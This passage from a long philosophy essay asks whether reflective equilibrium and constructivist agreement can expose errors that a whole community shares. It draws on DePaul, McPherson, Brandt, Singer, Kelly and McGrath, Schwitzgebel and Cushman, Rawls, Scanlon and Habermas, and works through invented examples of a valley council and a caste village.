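All the routes so far rely on something valley people already believe, or on evidence they can be brought to accept. DePaul allows for a much bigger change. He contrasts two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the conservative version, people revise their judgments only to remove conflicts, and they choose which to drop by how strongly they were committed to each at the start. DePaul remarks that once someone has listed those commitments, perhaps a machine could do the rest. He objects that this version seems to assume we begin with as much moral truth as we will ever have. In the radical version, people may revise any judgment if reflection leads them to, however committed to it they were at the start. Someone might read Marx or Nietzsche and be convinced by a whole new outlook.

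He also gives a role to experiences other than philosophical argument. Knight builds on this, arguing that people have a duty to seek out available experiences that might offset the biases of their upbringing. He suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if it contains no philosophy.

A valley woman might spend a winter in a hill village, sit through its meetings, and come home unable to believe that the villagers need the council. She may not have found a contradiction in her old views or learned a new theory. Only this kind of experience could correct a community whose beliefs all support its error. But she must be willing to go, and she must treat her change of mind as learning rather than as a sign that the villagers have deceived her.

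Her neighbours may disagree. DePaul's method excludes corrupting experiences, and the council would probably count her winter in the hills as one. A man who was mildly uneasy about the council may go to a rally and come home certain that hill people need a firm hand. The freedom to change one's mind wholesale allows both her change of mind and his. Knight's duty favours the winter over the rally, because valley people have already heard plenty from other valley people. But the duty is useful only to people who suspect that their experience has been one-sided.

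Millgram doubts that pressure towards equilibrium reliably produces large changes of view. He proposes treating equilibrium instead as a signal to start adopting hostile and unfamiliar views, perhaps tentatively. If the valley people did this, the comfortable fit among their beliefs would be a reason to send more visitors to the hills. Millgram also observes something that helps the defenders. In his experience, most positions, including his own, turn out to be incoherent when someone challenges them on their own terms. The valley's beliefs may look coherent mainly because nobody has challenged them very hard.

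### Is the method empty?

Whenever a critic identifies a source of error, defenders of wide equilibrium can add it to what people should reflect on. Singer concluded that the method was "close to vacuous". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz complained that it sends us back to ordinary philosophical argument and is not really a method in moral philosophy.

McPherson gives the fullest version of this charge in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*. He thinks a methodology for ethics should answer serious doubts about whether moral enquiry can succeed, settle disputes about how to conduct it, and be plausible in its own right. He argues that Rawls's methodology meets none of these standards.

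McPherson's argument about disputes is the closest to the emptiness charge. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that we should not trust judgments about duties and prohibitions because they are largely rationalisations of other psychological processes. McPherson thinks this argument fails but is reasonable. Wide equilibrium requires people to consider all reasonable arguments, including Greene's, and the method can't settle beforehand whether they should rely on the judgments he attacks. The same goes for every other dispute about which judgments deserve trust. The valley people face such a dispute when they have to choose between their own calm convictions and the historians' theory about rulers. They need help with that choice, but the method only requires them to think about it.

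McPherson argues that Rawls merely postpones the doubts about moral enquiry. If the aim is to describe our sense of justice, its reliability doesn't matter, but we still have to ask whether the resulting principles are correct. The valley people could describe their own sense of justice perfectly and still go on ruling the hills. The philosopher David Copp has defended the modest aim by arguing that people in a discipline must be able to tell whether they are achieving its goal. McPherson answers that an astrologer could use the same argument to dismiss evidence from astrophysics.

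McPherson also finds the method implausible because it depends so heavily on what people are disposed to accept. He imagines Joe, who notices a conflict in his judgments about capital punishment, responds by forming an unrelated belief about the value of art, and on reflection thinks this was reasonable. On McPherson's reading, the method has to treat Joe's revision as legitimate. The gambler's fallacy is a more realistic case. There are compelling arguments against it, but they may fail to persuade the people who commit it, so they could still hold it in wide equilibrium. This seems to me his most damaging point against using the method to detect shared errors.

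 An argument against the council could be perfectly sound, but if nobody in the valley finds it convincing, their equilibrium stays where it is.

Rawls admitted that nobody can complete wide reflection, and McPherson warns that trying to imitate the ideal may do harm. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited mental capacity could play perfectly by examining every possible line, but an ordinary player who tried this would play worse than usual. Also, the few theories that valley people would actually compare probably all come from valley authors.

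The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who defends Rawls's method, as calling the emptiness charge "largely correct". He thinks the charge is less damaging than it sounds because the method still forbids declaring in advance that some class of judgments or principles is justified on another basis, or excluding any class of considered judgments from the process. It requires us to decide which of them to accept on the same terms.

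McPherson agrees that this gives the method some content, but denies Scanlon's suggestion that it makes the method inescapable. Wide equilibrium can include a rival view only by giving it the weight that the person reflecting thinks it deserves. Someone who holds that certain evidence matters regardless of what the person reflecting thinks is still proposing a different method.

Scanlon's two exclusions help the valley's critics. The council can't protect its rule by citing a sacred text or founding charter that nobody may question, and it can't exclude a considered judgment because it comes from an unpopular moral outlook. But the prejudice against hill people is also a considered judgment, so it gets the same protection. Scanlon has shown that the method keeps every belief open to challenge, but not that someone will make the right challenge or that others will accept it.

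Knight's version does more, because it has people examine other societies, the causes of their own beliefs, and lives unlike theirs. But he admits that some prejudices may survive "in a rationalized form", and that very little can be done about a prejudice that outlasts the fullest reflection. He thinks this is no objection to the method, since every other way of justifying moral beliefs has the same limit.

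Scanlon thinks we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium, and still deny that he is justified in accepting the principles he reached. When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon would have them trace the difference to its source. They may have started from different judgments, considered different principles, or revised their views differently, and at each point they can ask who made the better decision. A traveller from a country where hill people sit on the council could go through these questions with a valley elder, and they might well find where the elder went wrong. But if everyone the elder knows has reached the same equilibrium as he has, there is no difference to trace.

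## The case that agreement inherits the errors of its starting judgments

Critics of reflective equilibrium think the valley elder, whose neighbours all share his conclusions, is the normal case. In their view, reflection mostly rearranges people's existing beliefs, so a community that starts with a shared mistake will probably end with the same mistake and better arguments for it. Richard Brandt, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer all made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s. Weissbord sets out their attacks and tries to answer them in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. All three critics were utilitarians of some kind, so they had a particular reason to distrust common moral judgments, which opponents of utilitarianism usually cite against it.

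### Confidence and credibility

A person seeking reflective equilibrium resolves conflicts among her beliefs by keeping the set she finds easier to accept as a whole. Her choice depends on how strongly she holds each belief, and Brandt objected that this strength is only a fact about her. He wrote in 1979 that "no reason has been offered" for thinking that people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs matches how credible those beliefs are. In his view a firm moral conviction starts out no better than fiction, and he asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

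An editor who notices that a character in a novel is in Paris and Rome on the same afternoon can correct the slip. The correction makes the novel more coherent, but it doesn't make its events any more likely to have happened. Similarly, a valley man who hears that hill villages store grain competently might decide that a valley trader must have taught them. This makes his beliefs consistent again without teaching him anything about hill people.

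Confidence is a better guide in some subjects than in morality. If forty people on a quay are sure that a ship was red, we know roughly how a red ship would have made them sure. Brandt objected that moral beliefs depend largely on the tradition someone grew up in. He wanted people to step outside their tradition and separate what is justified now from what merely used to be useful. He argued that reflective equilibrium is only an internal test and may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

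Scanlon thinks the justification comes from the process of identifying one's considered judgments, learning more about them, and perhaps modifying them while considering principles that might account for them. Knight, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, adds that someone who has reflected on all the relevant principles and arguments typically has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are half-formed, cover only a few cases, and contradict each other in some of those.

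That is plausible in general, but it can fail when the error is deep. Suppose the elder has reflected for twenty years, while his neighbour has never thought much about the hills. The neighbour sometimes takes a hill family's side in a dispute because he likes them. The elder has reasoned himself out of making such exceptions, so his view is more systematic than his neighbour's and wrong more often.

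Weissbord replies to Brandt that coherence was meant to be necessary for justification but not sufficient. Rawls also asks whether people would choose a principle in the original position, where nobody can tailor principles to his own circumstances. But Weissbord admits that Rawls still has to explain how this test provides an independent check. Hare thought it provided none, because Rawls adjusts his theory at every point to fit his own intuitions and would alter it again if the results didn't match them.

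### A cosy unanimity

Hare criticized Rawls's remark that only the views of the reader and the author count. He wrote that as long as Rawls could find plenty of people who shared "a cosy unanimity" with him, they would all congratulate themselves on having reached the truth. He thought that comparing a theory with people's actual moral judgments could test only an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do. Hare held that consensus should come at the end of a moral argument, which should start only from agreement about facts, logic and the interests of the people affected.

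Hare's rule would stop valley people from taking "the council ought to rule the hills" as a premise, but much of their prejudice could still enter the argument as a supposed fact about what hill people can do. The rule also leaves very little to argue from. Hare believed that the logic of moral language could make up for this, because anyone who says that others ought to receive some treatment must accept the same treatment for themselves if they were in the others' position. Many philosophers doubt that logic is enough, and if it isn't, some moral belief has to serve as a premise.

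Singer asked in 1974 why Rawls treated common moral judgments as a sound starting point, when we could just as well assume that they come from "discarded religious systems", from warped views of sex, or from customs that once helped some group to survive. In *Ethics and intuitions* (2005), he gave the example of people raised in a society that Christianity dominated for nearly two thousand years. They may no longer accept its authority, but they may find it hard to give up the intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that came with it. They learned these from parents and teachers who were believers or had learned from believers.

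A shared error can therefore outlive the doctrine that caused it. Even if the ten doctors had thrown away their textbook years ago, new doctors could still underrate women's pain because they trained under people who had read it, and no one would think to check the book.

A belief with an embarrassing origin can still be true, though. Churches, for example, also taught that murder is wrong. To cast doubt on a belief, a critic has to show that its source would have produced it whether or not it was true, and Singer's list doesn't show this for any particular belief.

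Singer wanted philosophers to accept the implications of a soundly based moral theory even if they overturn common views on major issues. *Utilitarian Practical Ethics* quotes his warning that moral philosophy otherwise "serves only to preserve the status quo". But judging that a theory is soundly based seems to require trusting some moral belief, so his critics can ask which beliefs deserve that trust.

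### A sincere believer in random killing

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave Brandt's objection a sharper form in 2010. One can set out their argument in six steps:

1. A judgment counts as considered if the person makes it in the right circumstances, whatever its content.
2. In those circumstances someone could sincerely judge that "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly".
3. The method then asks her to make her beliefs coherent, which she can do by keeping this judgment and giving up whatever conflicts with it.
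4. She could therefore follow the method perfectly and still believe in random killing at the end.
5. Her belief would not be reasonable.
6. So following the method perfectly is not enough to make someone's moral beliefs reasonable.

Kelly and McGrath contrast her with someone who studies fruit flies and starts with baseless assumptions about them. They think he is bound to correct or abandon those assumptions if he applies the best scientific methods correctly.

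Rechnitzer and Schmidt challenge the fifth step. They point out that claims that look absurd sometimes turn out to be right, and give Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as an example. If the belief in random killing really survived wide reflection, the believer could explain why it had seemed absurd and defend it. It would then be reasonable for her to hold it, although other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

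This is hard to accept when a whole community shares the error. Valley people who had reflected widely enough would be reasonable to go on ruling the hills, even while hill people who had reached a different equilibrium reasonably resisted them. The valley people would still not have discovered their mistake.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt mainly reply to the third and fourth steps. They grant that the judgment might count as considered, although they wonder whether the believer would accept that someone could kill her at random too. But they deny that she can just keep it and discard whatever conflicts with it. Wide reflection also requires her to look for systematic principles and consider alternatives from people she regards as peers or experts. Many arguments oppose random killing, for instance those from human rights or the Golden Rule, while it is very hard to think of one in favor whose premises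 are all credible.

They borrow a related example from Daniels, the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously. Daniels thought that people could in principle revise this judgment, but only if they found a vastly different equilibrium much more acceptable than their own, and that we might have to imagine people quite unlike any we know.

This seems right about random killing, but it is much less reassuring about shared errors. The believer would give up her belief in random killing because it is eccentric and conflicts with almost everything else she thinks and with the views of nearly everyone she talks to. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that their verdict rests on empirical assumptions about the moral commitments people actually have. In the valley, by contrast, the scholars' theories and the opinions of respected neighbours all support the council's rule, and the dissenter's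 judgment looks eccentric. The pressures that would remove a belief in random killing would probably remove her objection too. Kelly and McGrath would have given their opponents a harder problem by choosing a belief that many people have actually held.

Knight defends reflective equilibrium by comparing the believer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. Such a scientist may appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, but we don't usually blame scientific method for this. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also object that Kelly and McGrath never say what the fruit-fly researcher's baseless assumptions are, or how the best scientific methods would remove them.

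The comparison works well for one stubborn person but less well for a community. Fruit flies inherit their traits in the same ratios whatever their observers believe, so even if every biologist made the same mistake about inheritance, the flies would keep producing results that didn't fit it. Valley people who all share a moral prejudice may never find anything that conflicts with it, unless some of their other moral beliefs do.

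### Starting only from justified judgments

Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgments that already have some justification. Rechnitzer and Schmidt call this a strong filter, because it admits a judgment only if there are positive reasons to believe it, whereas Rawls's weak filter just removes obvious errors. Kelly and McGrath think this requirement leaves reflective equilibrium with a minor role. The interesting question is then what makes some starting judgments more reasonable than others and how we can recognise them, and we can't use the method to answer it.

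Whether a community in error could apply this remedy depends on what "justified" means. Suppose a judgment is justified if it fits the evidence a person has. A valley child hears from her parents and teachers, and reads in every book in the school, that hill people can't govern themselves, and nobody she trusts says otherwise. She is probably justified in believing it, so the prejudice passes the filter. Suppose instead that a judgment is justified only if it comes from a source that reliably leads to moral truth. The prejudice now fails, but valley people can't tell, because they consider their parents and teachers reliable, so they could apply the filter sincerely and still admit everything they already believed.

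The filter might even do harm. The woman who came home from her winter in the hills has a strong impression that the villagers don't need the council, but she has no theory to support it, and the books in the school library contradict it. If her neighbours decided which judgments were justified enough to consider, they would very likely exclude hers.

Kelly and McGrath could fairly reply that they were describing what reasonable belief requires and never claimed to offer a way to find mistakes. But the valley people could accept their whole argument and be no better able to find their own mistakes.

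Rechnitzer and Schmidt raise a different problem, which is that the filter itself needs to be justified. They think people could justify it by using reflective equilibrium at a more general level, but that would have to be done without the filter, so the method can't depend on having a filter. They also worry that someone who starts by selecting her most secure beliefs will be more reluctant to change them later. They would admit even a hunch and leave the sorting to the process, so the returning traveller would at least get her impression considered, though her neighbours would still have to give it some weight.

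### Experiments on philosophers

Reflective equilibrium can separate sound judgments from mistaken ones only if reflection can correct the judgments people start with. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested this on professional philosophers, who should be unusually good at such reflection.

In their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical moral cases in different orders. Some cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. Others concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, or moral luck, where people seem to deserve more blame because of results they didn't control. The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree. It also substantially affected which general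 principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The effect on principles is more worrying for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher uses her principles to correct her other judgments, so if she accepted a principle partly because she happened to read one case before another, the reading order may affect those judgments too.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015), the second study, tested whether stopping to think would reduce these biases. It compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields, using versions of the trolley problem to test for order effects and a puzzle about choosing between two programmes for fighting a disease to test for framing effects. One wording of the puzzle describes how many people each programme would save and the other how many would die, although the outcomes are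 the same. The philosophers showed substantial effects of both kinds, no smaller than those of the other academics.

The researchers also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". The delay reduced neither effect. This weakens the hope that people can compensate for order effects by considering a case in several ways, though they may be able to with more than a delay and a prompt.

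Some philosophers had argued that training would protect them from biases found in the public. Tobia et al. point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They considered the evidence against it at the time to be limited. It included the order effects from 2012 and a finding that extraversion can predict some of philosophers' intuitions. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the order effects, which persisted even when the researchers controlled for reflection, expertise and familiarity with the cases.

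These results don't transfer easily to whole communities. A delay during an experiment is nothing like years of wide reflection, and the cases are puzzles that leave many people torn. It's hard to imagine anyone changing her mind about slavery because she read about something else first. Order effects also tend to differ from person to person. If half the philosophers in a department met the footbridge case first and half met the switch case first, much of the effect should cancel when they pool their judgments. It would become a shared error only if they all met the cases in the same order, as might happen if most lecturers introduce the switch case first.

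Still, the philosophers presumably didn't want the order of two cases to decide a moral question. If reflection doesn't remove a bias that people don't want, it seems less likely to remove a prejudice that they are prepared to defend.

### How far debunking reaches

Singer based his argument about the footbridge case on Greene's brain-scanning experiments. Greene had predicted that cases of direct, personal violence would produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than impersonal cases such as throwing a switch. He also predicted that people who approved of pushing would take longer to answer, because they had to overcome an emotional reaction. Both predictions held, though Singer called the results preliminary.

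For decades philosophers had looked for a principle to explain why pushing is wrong and throwing the switch is right. One candidate was that pushing uses the stranger merely as a means of saving the others. But most people also approve of diverting the trolley onto a loop where a large man's body will stop it, and that uses him as a means too. Singer suggested that there may be no such principle, because evolution could explain why the cases feel different without giving any reason to think they differ morally.

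Folke Tersman explains in *Fresh Air?* why utilitarians had a stake in whether moral reactions count as evidence. Their theory implies that it could be right to kill one person to give small benefits to a large enough number of others. Many people find this appalling and reject utilitarianism because of it, but their objection fails if such reactions are not evidence.

Singer had already largely conceded Tersman's point that people can use debunking arguments within wide equilibrium. In 2005 he did not object to an equilibrium wide enough to let people reject all ordinary moral beliefs. The harder question is how many beliefs these arguments remove.

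In the lecture *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill tries to improve on Singer's argument. People's immediate moral judgments come indirectly from fast mental processes that trade some accuracy for speed. These processes work well enough in a limited range of everyday circumstances. Reflective equilibrium turns their results into general principles, so it will predictably give wrong answers outside that range. Butterfill compares it to Aristotle's physics, which is useful for many ordinary purposes but false as a general theory. Presumably everyone has these processes, so everyone would share the errors.

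Butterfill lists several possible objections. Wide equilibrium may do much more than systematise fast reactions, and the evidence for this division of mental processes may be weak. Fast processes might cope better with unfamiliar problems than he assumes. Similarly, *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites work by J. Woodward and J. Allman that defends emotional intuitions as harmless shortcuts.

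The argument also seems to miss the worst cases of collective moral error. It predicts mistakes about unfamiliar problems, which Greene defines as those where we lack adequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. People in slave-owning societies had plenty of cultural and personal experience of slavery and still approved of it.

Debunking arguments can also undermine the principles their proponents prefer. Singer's argument needs the premise that it makes no moral difference whether a killing happens at close quarters. That is itself a moral judgment, and he accepts that brain scans alone can't establish any moral view. He also thinks a moral theory could require us to ignore our ordinary judgments and do whatever has the best consequences. But the appeal of that principle could be debunked in the same way, since it may come from evolved sympathy, or utilitarians may have learned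 to value impartiality from their teachers. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that a consequentialist who gives intuitions little weight needs a compelling reason for doing so, or she merely assumes that her own methodology is correct. The paper finds a reason in the neuroscience, but concludes that intuitions should keep a modest role and that we needn't reject reflective equilibrium entirely.

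Singer could answer that the people who approved of pushing showed more activity in brain areas associated with cognition, so their judgment relied more on reasoning, but people can reason their way to terrible conclusions. A soldier who talks himself into shooting prisoners has also overridden an emotional reaction. A better answer is that evolution would favour care for relatives and for people who return favours, so it doesn't explain equal concern for everyone well. This may protect impartial principles from the evolutionary argument, though not from Singer's own argument about upbringing.

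Relying on principles instead of judgments about cases doesn't avoid the problem either. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected the philosophers' principles, and Butterfill extends his conclusion to debatable moral principles.

If debunking removed every moral belief, we could no longer say that slavery was a mistake. So people have to use it selectively, and they need some moral beliefs to decide where it applies. Debunking works best when a judgment varies with something that the people making it consider irrelevant. No philosopher thinks that the order of two examples changes what is right, so a philosopher who learns that the order changed her answer has to admit a problem. But if a critic showed the valley elder that his verdicts depend on which side of the ridge a person was born, he would agree and see no problem, because he thinks birthplace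 matters.

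## The case that fair agreement decides what is right

The valley elder and everyone he knows think birthplace matters. A moral realist would say they have all missed a fact. A constructivist would say they are wrong because people choosing their rules under fair conditions would not accept one that depends on which side of a ridge someone was born on.

Constructivists treat fair agreement like the result of an election, whereas the critics in the last section treated agreement like a jury's verdict, and a poor one. If twelve jurors agree that a man stole a horse, their agreement is evidence against him, but he had either stolen it or not before they met. In a properly run election for mayor, the votes make the winner the mayor, and nobody can later discover that her opponent really won unless something was wrong with the election.

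Rawls stated this position most starkly in lectures he gave in 1980. Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, quotes his claim that apart from the procedure for constructing principles of justice, "there are no moral facts". People who choose fairly don't detect a moral order that existed before they chose. (Jezzi adds that Rawls presented himself as explaining this view and not as defending it.)

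### Three ways of making agreement fair

In Rawls's original position, imaginary parties choose principles for their society's main institutions from a list that includes his own principles and two kinds of utilitarianism. A "veil of ignorance" hides their sex, religion, wealth, talents and aims, and their society's history, but they keep a general knowledge of subjects such as economics and psychology. Since they don't know their own aims, Rawls has each of them try to get as much as possible of the "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of income and wealth.

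The veil most obviously removes favouritism, since nobody can favour her own class without knowing which one it is. It also removes bargaining power. In John Locke's social contract, people know who they are when they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains how all women, and men without enough property, might then rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government. Behind the veil, a rich man doesn't know that he is rich, so he can't use his wealth to hold out for better terms.

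The most important bias for shared errors is probably the one that people acquire from their own institutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that growing up under an institution habituates people to it and so biases them in its favour. The veil therefore hides people's actual desires, so nobody can defend an institution by pointing to desires it produced.

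In Scanlon's theory, which he calls contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. There is no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are. They consider each other's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to one another.

Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains how to apply the test. Suppose the older workers in a workshop hide an apprentice's tools for fun. Each joke delays him five minutes, but the jokes happen daily, so he falls behind and loses wages. We compare a rule that permits the jokes with a rule that forbids them by asking what each person's life would be like if everyone adopted that rule. The strongest objection to permitting the jokes is the apprentice's lost wages, which outweighs the strongest objection to forbidding them, one worker's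 lost amusement. The apprentice can therefore reasonably reject the rule that permits the jokes, and nobody can reasonably reject the rule that forbids them.

It makes no difference whether five or fifty workers enjoy the jokes, because each can object only on his own behalf. A majority therefore cannot win by adding up small benefits. The test also corrects for meekness. Scanlon rejected a simpler theory, on which an act is right if the people it affects accept the justification for it, because some people think their own interests matter less than other people's. An apprentice who believes he deserves the jokes could still reasonably reject the rule, because the test depends on what people in his position have reason to want, not on his unusually low opinion of himself.

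Scanlon doubts that self-interested choice behind a veil of ignorance has much to do with moral justification. Rawls argued that if the parties knew everything about themselves, unanimous agreement would settle "only a few rather obvious cases", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) holds that the valid norms are those that "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a discussion. The discussion must meet four conditions: nobody with something relevant to say is left out, everyone has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and only the better argument persuades them. These conditions rule out intimidation and exclusion. Someone who applies Rawls's or Scanlon's test alone may also misjudge what other people care about. Habermas guards against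 this error by having the people concerned, including the apprentice, argue with each other and speak for themselves.

No actual discussion fully meets these conditions, so Habermas also has to ask what people could agree to. The Heritage Foundation's critical essay *Morality and Modernity* quotes him as saying that discussion tests whether a norm can be impartially justified, "be it actually recognized or not".

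In all three theories, a collective moral error is a gap between what a community accepts and what its members would accept under the stated conditions.

### A caste rule that everyone accepts

Imagine a village of a hundred families, ten of which must carry away everyone's waste. The carriers may not own land or draw water from the main well, and their children inherit these restrictions. The village religion teaches that souls are born into carrier families because of wrongs they committed in earlier lives. Everyone, including the carriers, believes this and thinks the arrangement is just.

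We can begin by hiding from each party which family she belongs to, but this may not be enough. If she still believes the religion, she may think she would deserve to be a carrier if she turned out to be one, and so choose the caste rule impartially.

Rawls's veil also hides her religious convictions, so she can't use the doctrine to defend the rule, and it hides that the carriers are content. Some utilitarians use a thinner veil, behind which a person knows what everyone wants but not who she is. There she would find a hundred families in favour of the rule and none against, so she might well keep it. Behind Rawls's veil she knows only that people in general tend to accept the arrangements they grow up with.

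She now has to compare the caste rule with equal opportunity. Suppose we could score how well each family lives. Under the caste rule, the ninety other families score 11 and the ten carrier families score 2, while under equal opportunity every family scores 10. The average under the caste rule is (90 × 11 + 10 × 2) ÷ 100 = 10.1, slightly above 10. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who didn't know who she would be should maximise average well-being, so with these numbers she would choose the caste rule. If the carriers scored 0, the average would fall to 9.9 and she would reject it.

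Rawls thinks the parties should compare the worst positions they might end up in, which score 2 under the caste rule and 10 under equal opportunity. They also have to be able to keep their agreement whoever they turn out to be, and they have strong reasons not to gamble with their basic liberties or self-respect. They would therefore reject the caste rule. At least when the numbers are this close, that conclusion depends on Rawls's views about what the parties want and how much risk they should take, as well as on the veil.

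If Rawls is right about those, the whole village is mistaken, even though nobody in it objects. Scanlon's test gives the same result, since losing land and water for life is a much greater burden than carrying one's own waste. The result of Habermas's test is less certain, because the carriers might join the discussion and sincerely defend the rule. Habermas could answer that people who have learned since childhood that they deserve their position are not free of pressure, but then someone else has to decide that the carriers' agreement doesn't count.

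The villagers could also reject Rawls's thought experiment on the grounds that the veil hides the most relevant fact about each person. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. Rawls replied that the original position creates no new obligations and is meant "to help us work out what we now think". This reply works for a reader who already believes that people are free and equal, because she is committed to whatever follows from that belief. The villagers don't believe it, so they can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Rawls can use his theory to explain why they are wrong, but it may not help them discover their error.

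### Agreement without a claim to truth

In 1980 Rawls called his principles of justice the ones "most reasonable for us", given our conception of ourselves as free and equal members of a democratic society. He preferred this to calling them true, though he allowed that particular judgments based on them could be true. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he went further and neither affirmed nor denied any general account of moral truth.

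Rawls's reason was that in a free society, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. A Catholic may think that justice comes from God, while a utilitarian thinks it comes from human well-being. If Rawls had claimed that one of these accounts was true, he would have been asking many reasonable citizens to give up their deepest beliefs to accept his principles. He wanted principles that the Catholic and the utilitarian could both accept without changing those beliefs.

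Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian might support it because persecution causes misery. This differs from a truce, which each side would break once it was strong enough to win.

Full reflective equilibrium describes the same ideal from the point of view of citizens' reasoning. Everyone's wide equilibrium includes the same conception of justice, and each citizen has taken the others' arguments into account. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, sees this social side of justification throughout Rawls's work and cites Rawls's remark that justification should be an "omnilogue", a discussion that includes every point of view.

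An overlapping consensus is a poor test for shared errors about equality, because Rawls counts only reasonable outlooks, whose holders already accept fair terms of cooperation between free and equal citizens. If the village had three religions, each with its own justification of the caste rule, the villagers would agree for different moral reasons, but Rawls would not count their outlooks as reasonable. He has to assume that caste is unjust before he can exclude them.

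Rawls also limited the reach of his principles. In *A Theory of Justice* he had described the original position as a way of seeing human life from all social and temporal points of view. By 1993 he claimed only that his principles were objective for reasonable people who think of themselves as free and equal citizens. He could still criticise a democracy that professes equality but denies some citizens the vote, but he had less basis for criticising the caste village.

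### Who chooses the conditions?

Someone has to decide what makes an agreement fair, and that person may share the community's errors. Rawls started from weak, widely shared conditions, then adjusted them and his considered judgments to fit each other. A villager who is sure that the caste rule is just could do the same. If the parties behind the veil of ignorance reject the rule, he could change the conditions so that they know their caste. Alican suspects something similar of Rawls, whose procedure keeps confirming his own liberal outlook.

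A dispute about the family shows how a shared assumption might enter a description of fair conditions. Rawls suggested in 1971 that we could think of the parties as heads of families, so that they would care about the next generation. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin argued that this made them men, and that wives "go completely unrepresented in the original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that both parents could be heads of a family, and that the parties don't know their own sex anyway. In the revised edition, Rawls offered another way to protect future generations, in which the parties choose principles on the assumption that earlier generations followed the same ones. Okin's criticism shows that a description of fair conditions may need correcting by someone who notices whom it leaves out.

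Defenders of Rawls can answer that people are less likely to be wrong about the conditions for a fair agreement than about particular practices. The villagers probably agree that a landowner shouldn't write the rules for dividing water between his own field and his neighbour's. They can accept this whatever they think about carriers, and later discover consequences they didn't expect. This answer is good when the shared error is a kind of favouritism, but much weaker when the error concerns who counts as an equal, because the veil depends on an answer to that question.

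A constructivist could instead say that the right conditions are a matter of fact, and that the villagers have got them wrong. But then at least one moral truth doesn't depend on agreement. Jezzi mentions a related worry, that describing the people who choose as "free and equal" already brings moral content into the theory. Some constructivists may accept this and claim only to derive principles of justice from more basic moral ideas. Agreement then can't correct an error in those ideas.

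The parties know nothing of their society's history, and they choose principles for an ideal society in which everyone will comply with them. Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, argued that we can't use such principles to assess a society with a long history of racial injustice. The encyclopedia answers that we need a standard of perfect justice to measure how far a society falls short of it. We may need that standard, but we also need history to decide what the veil should hide. We know that it should hide race partly because we know how often people have used race as an excuse for injustice.

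### Do the reasons do all the work?

The parties reject the caste rule because it would deprive them of land, water and self-respect. Those reasons may be enough to make the rule unjust without any agreement. David Hume made a similar objection to Locke in the eighteenth century. He argued that people should keep an agreement to obey their government because doing so is useful to the public. But public usefulness already explains why they should obey, so the agreement adds nothing.

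In reply, the encyclopedia compares agreement to the rules of inference in a mathematical proof. A theorem depends on those rules as well as on its axioms. Similarly, the original position collects the relevant reasons and connects them to a conclusion. This gives agreement a use, but it makes Rawls's procedure look less like an election, in which the votes make someone mayor. Mathematicians don't usually think that proving a theorem makes it true.

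The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that Scanlon faces a version of the same problem. If people could reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, we would have to know which acts are wrong before we could use the test. Scanlon therefore doesn't allow "because it is wrong" as an objection. People may cite only what a principle would do to them, and whether an act is wrong depends on how their objections compare.

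However, Scanlon allows objections to the way a principle imposes a burden. Suppose a lawn will survive if one person in ten walks on it. I can reject a rule that reserves this privilege for a racial minority, even if the alternative is that nobody may walk there, because the rule treats race as a good reason for giving some people an advantage. A carrier could object to the caste rule in the same way. But his neighbours think birth is a good reason, since they believe it reveals how someone behaved in a previous life. They could apply Scanlon's test sincerely and conclude that the carrier's objection is unreasonable. The carrier would still have his objection about land and water, but his neighbours might discount it too, as we discount a thief's objection to prison.

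According to Suikkanen, Scanlon conceded in 2004 that he should not have presented contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness. He now treats it as a view about which standards we should use to judge our actions and what reasons support them. This makes him less vulnerable to the objection, but it also moves him away from the claim that agreement makes acts right or wrong.

### Those who cannot take part

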